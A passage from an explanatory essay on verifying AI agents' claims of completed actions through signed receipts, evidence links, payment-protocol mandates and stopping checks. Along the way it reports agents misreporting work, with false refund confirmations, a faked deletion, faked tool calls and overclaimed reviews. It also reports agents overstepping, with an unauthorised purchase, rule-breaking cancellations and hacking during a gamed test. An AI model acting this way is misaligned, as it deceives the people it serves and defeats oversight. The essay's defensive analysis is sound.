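The application has to create the key before its first attempt and reuse it for every retry. If the agent writes a new request with a new key, the passenger may receive $1,372. The payment system must also save the key and the refund in a single step. If it saved them separately, a crash between the two saves could leave a refund with no key, and the next retry would pay again.

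### Running the procedure against failures

The receipt catches some failures easily and others only if someone looks again later.

| Failure | What the software finds | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made the call | No receipt | The missing receipt |
| The refund went to the wrong card | A valid receipt with another card number | The match with the request |
| The agent attached a receipt from an earlier refund | A valid receipt with an old time and a different key | The freshness check and the request key |
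| The airline reversed the refund the next day | A valid, recent receipt that matches the request | A new lookup after the reversal |

If the agent put the wrong card into the request, the receipt will match the request and the check for a wrong card will miss the error. The application should therefore take the card from the original payment, not from anything the agent wrote.

Checking only that a receipt is recent is also a weak test. A passenger with two tickets at the same price might get a refund for one at noon, and at one o'clock the agent could attach that receipt to a false claim that it had refunded the other. The receipt would be recent and show the correct amount and card, but its request key would be different.

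A check made on the first day can't catch the reversal on the second. A receipt is evidence of what happened at 14:02, so "checked" should always be followed by the time of the check. A passenger who is about to spend the money should have the software check again.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt doesn't show that the agent requested the right thing. In Im's airline tests, the agents that cancelled reservations against the rules would have received valid receipts. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

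A receipt also doesn't show that the agent did everything the passenger asked. If the passenger asked for refunds on two tickets and the agent requested only one, the receipt for that refund will pass every check. To catch the omission, the software would need a list of everything the passenger asked for, which someone has to draw up without relying on the agent's account of the job.

The issuer may also lie, or issue an accurate receipt for the wrong action. In one case, an agent reset its mail program and said this had deleted a secret, but the email was still on the server. The mail program could have signed an accurate receipt for the reset. The receipt should come from the system that holds the money, the message or the booking. If that system signs a false record, the signature won't reveal the error, but it will make it hard for the company to deny later that it issued the record.

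### Who signs

Designs differ most in who holds the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) gives the key to the software that runs the agent's tool calls. For every call, this software signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output (short codes that change if the data does). It also extracts facts such as the number of emails a search found. The model labels each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it, and a program compares the claim with the receipt.

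Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. The system caught 91% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It caught 94.2% of claims about calls that never happened, though a missing receipt should in principle expose all of them.

Suppose an airline sends 10,000 confirmations and 1,000 are false, close to the estimate from Advani's data. At these rates, the system would flag 910 of the false confirmations and 360 true ones. Of the 8,730 it let through, 90 would be false, or about 1%. If only 100 of the 10,000 were false, the system would flag 91 of them and 396 true ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. That is tolerable if the airline can look up each flagged refund automatically. But Basu acknowledges that planted falsehoods may be easier to catch than real ones.

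These receipts help the company more than the customer because they use a simpler kind of signature, in which the same secret key both signs and checks. A passenger who had the key to check a receipt could also forge one. In the published format, the signature covers the fingerprint of the tool's output but not the facts extracted from that output, so a careful checker would extract those facts again.

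Keeping the evidence on the agent's side carries a further risk, because a log is poor evidence if the agent can write to it. Smyth and colleagues describe how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated agents that had hacked into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

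In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore moves the signing key to the service that the agent calls. After carrying out or refusing a request, the service writes a receipt with the status "success", "error" or "denied". It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then signs it and adds it to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The owner later searches the log and checks the signatures. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key.

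Anyone who steals that key can sign false receipts and backdate them. Figuera deals with this by checking whether the key was still valid when the log recorded the receipt, a time the thief can't change.

Missing receipts are a harder problem, because an agent that never calls a service produces no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether it was idle or acted somewhere else. A log could also return only ten of its twenty receipts, and all ten would pass verification. A dishonest service could sign false receipts for the company running the agent.

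The biggest obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption at zero. Banks and payment companies may be the easiest to persuade, since they already record every transaction. The design serves the agent's owner, so a passenger dealing with an airline's agent would need a receipt they could read themselves.

### Linking a sentence to its evidence

An agent can attach genuine evidence to the wrong sentence. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) link in a single record the agent's exact sentence, the passage it cites, the version of that source and the steps the agent had taken. They swapped parts between records 1,280 times, and their checker detected 1,275 of the swaps. When a claim came from a different record, linking everything detected 99% of cases, compared with 18% for keeping a citation and a log side by side and 23% for also adding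 a shared run number.

An intact record still doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues' simplest test for support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. By that test, "refund of $686 refused" supports "refund of $686 issued". In a set of 20 examples, the test accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims. A stricter version that also compared numbers and names and looked for contradictions accepted none. In a set of 384 pairs, a check for conflicts still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims.

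Comparing an answer with its source matters most for catching false assurances about a policy. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the airline's real bereavement page, so a check that the source was genuine would have passed. Only comparing the answer with the page would have shown that they disagreed.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that rejects a claim unless it points to the right kind of evidence. A claim about the order of two events, for instance, must point to exactly two events in the log. A claim that something did not happen has no log entry to point to, so it must name the tool or piece of data in question, and the system checks whether that tool or data is absent.

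Some claims need a person's judgement. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links each of an agent's conclusions to the actions, files and tests behind it. A manager who doubts a conclusion can follow the links back to the original output instead of reading the whole log. The underlying records are exact copies, but another AI agent decides how to group and link them, so a link marked "supports" is that agent's interpretation. The paper's two case studies, on air-quality data and on code, illustrate the tool but don't establish whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

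### What Google's payment protocol records

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2 depends on signed permissions called *mandates*. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who will be away during the purchase signs an "open" mandate with limits, such as a particular pair of shoes for less than $100. The user has to approve this mandate on a screen that no language model controls. When the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant checks it against the limits.

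A mandate proves that the user authorised a purchase, but it isn't evidence that the purchase went through, because the user signs an open mandate before the agent has found an item to buy.

In AP2, the merchant's Checkout Receipt contains a status, the issuer, the time, a fingerprint of the mandate, and either an order number or an error. The fingerprint prevents an agent from passing off a receipt for one purchase as proof of another. The merchant's payment processor signs a separate Payment Receipt. In docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, third-party software that implements the protocol, the record of a successful payment includes a confirmation number from the merchant and may also include one from the processor and one from the payment network.

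The checkout status can only be "Success" or "Error", and it isn't entirely clear what "Success" means. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to return the receipt once it has accepted or rejected the mandate, but elsewhere describes the receipt as coming "upon completion". The safest reading is that "Success" means the merchant has taken the order. In the earlier example of the café and its oven, the records could prove that the café's agent had permission to buy and that the supplier took the order, but not that the oven had shipped.

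*draft-stone-vcap-ap2-binding-00* similarly objects that AP2 lets a payment wait for confirmation of delivery without defining what counts as confirmation. The draft offers its own add-on as the solution, which is a reason to stress the gap, but nothing in the Checkout Receipt's list of fields contradicts the claim.

AP2 has no status for an unknown outcome either. To prevent double purchases, it forbids an agent to present another open mandate until the agent has received a rejection of the previous one. If the reply gets lost, the agent has to wait, and somebody still has to find out what happened.

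The protocol's two kinds of mandate cover checkouts and payments, so the airline passenger's refund would need a different record. Because the receipts go to the shopping agent and to payment companies, the user may still learn the result from the agent's own message. Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

The AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel points out that it wouldn't expressly require records linked across the companies involved in a purchase, which the customer with the unwanted shirt would need.

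### Software that withholds the word "confirmed"

One objection to attaching evidence to confirmations is that people won't check it. They tend to trust citations they haven't opened, and very few passengers will examine a digital signature. A reference number or a "verified" badge could make a false confirmation more persuasive.

Software can check the evidence behind an agent's claims and withhold the word "confirmed" if anything is wrong. Liu (2026) tested such a system in *When May an Agent Stop?* Before the agent starts, a developer lists what a finished answer must contain. When the agent wants to finish, it submits its claims with the tool results that support them. Ordinary code checks that each result exists, came from a successful call and concerns the right person and dates, then repeats any calculation. If a check fails, the code sends the agent back to work with the reason for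 the failure.

Liu compared this with the stopping rules of an existing agent system on questions about invented data. In 66 runs, the agent started without all the evidence it needed but could still get it. The existing system declared the task complete too early in 40 of these runs, and the new system in none. Across all 132 runs, including those that started with all the evidence, the new system reached a supported answer in 97 and the existing system in 92, so the stricter rule did not stop agents from finishing.

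An AI judge that read the whole log did worse on both incomplete and completed runs. It let the agent finish too early in 18 of the 66 incomplete runs and sent it back to work in 21 of the 66 completed ones.

These results make the system look somewhat better than it is. Most of the faults were ones its checks were built to catch, though it also made no premature claims in 18 runs with three kinds of fault that Liu had held back. The tasks were artificial, and one model did all of them. The system also relies on the developer's list and the software that records the tool results. If the list leaves out the passenger's second ticket, the code will approve an answer that leaves it out too.

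The cost seems low for all of these designs:

| Design | Added time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Basu | About 12 milliseconds per answer | Labels from the model, which some models omit in up to 15% of answers |
| Figuera | About 0.5 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.3 to check it | 467 bytes per receipt, plus the time to send it to a public log |
| Hu and colleagues | About 2 milliseconds per run | About 17 seconds if the checker repeats the whole run |
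| Liu | About 2.3 seconds per run | About 4,650 tokens (pieces of text the model processes), or a quarter of a cent |

Checking 100,000 refunds at a quarter of a cent each would cost about $250. In the earlier example, customers lost $50,000 when 1% of 100,000 confirmations of $50 refunds were false. Connecting the agent to the payment records and deciding what each kind of task requires would probably cost more than the checks themselves.

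The company also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Basu suggests a strict mode that blocks the message, for uses such as financial trading, and a milder one that delivers it with a warning. A warning is a poor choice for a refund because customers will skim past it. When the software blocks a message, it should show the passenger the true status instead, such as "We don't yet know whether your refund went through, and we'll write again by 6 pm."

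A model that is blocked from writing "confirmed" can still write "You're all set!" Code should therefore write the status in a part of the screen that the model can't change, and a second check should scan the rest of the message for claims of success. *Epistemic Guard* includes such a check on the agent's text after each turn.

Recipients who can easily check for themselves may still help, as the simulated customers in Advani's telecom tasks perhaps did.

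### Tasks with no system of record

A log can show which files an agent opened and which lines reached the model, though no log can show whether the agent read them with care. Even this limited record would correct many false reports. Every line reached the model in only 19.3% of the OverclaimBench runs, according to Smyth and colleagues. Software could automatically attach to each review the share of lines that reached the model, with a fingerprint of every file so that readers know which version the agent saw.

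But an agent can be shown a faulty line and still miss the fault, so a manager needs to test how well the agent reads. One option is to plant a few known errors in a copy of the documents and see whether the agent reports them. Before using their planted errors, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reported each one when it reviewed only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the error once they had removed it. Without that step, a missed error might be too obscure to find.

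Suppose the manager plants three errors and treats each as a separate trial. At the 83.2% reporting rate from OverclaimBench, an agent that had read everything would miss all three only about 0.5% of the time, so missing all three is strong evidence that it skipped the material. Missing only one means little, because an agent that had read everything would do that about 35% of the time. The calculation is rough, since the rates vary by task and an agent that misses one error will probably miss similar ones.

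Planted errors also test only for problems like those the manager thought of, and an agent may recognise them as a test. A second review by a person or a different model can find other problems, although two models may miss the same problems.

The agent can also make its report easier to confirm by claiming less. No record can confirm the claim "I reviewed all 221 files and the rest of the code is clean". If the agent instead writes "I opened 175 of the 221 files and found three defects; the list of unopened files is below", software could confirm most of that, and a programmer could confirm the defects by looking at the code.
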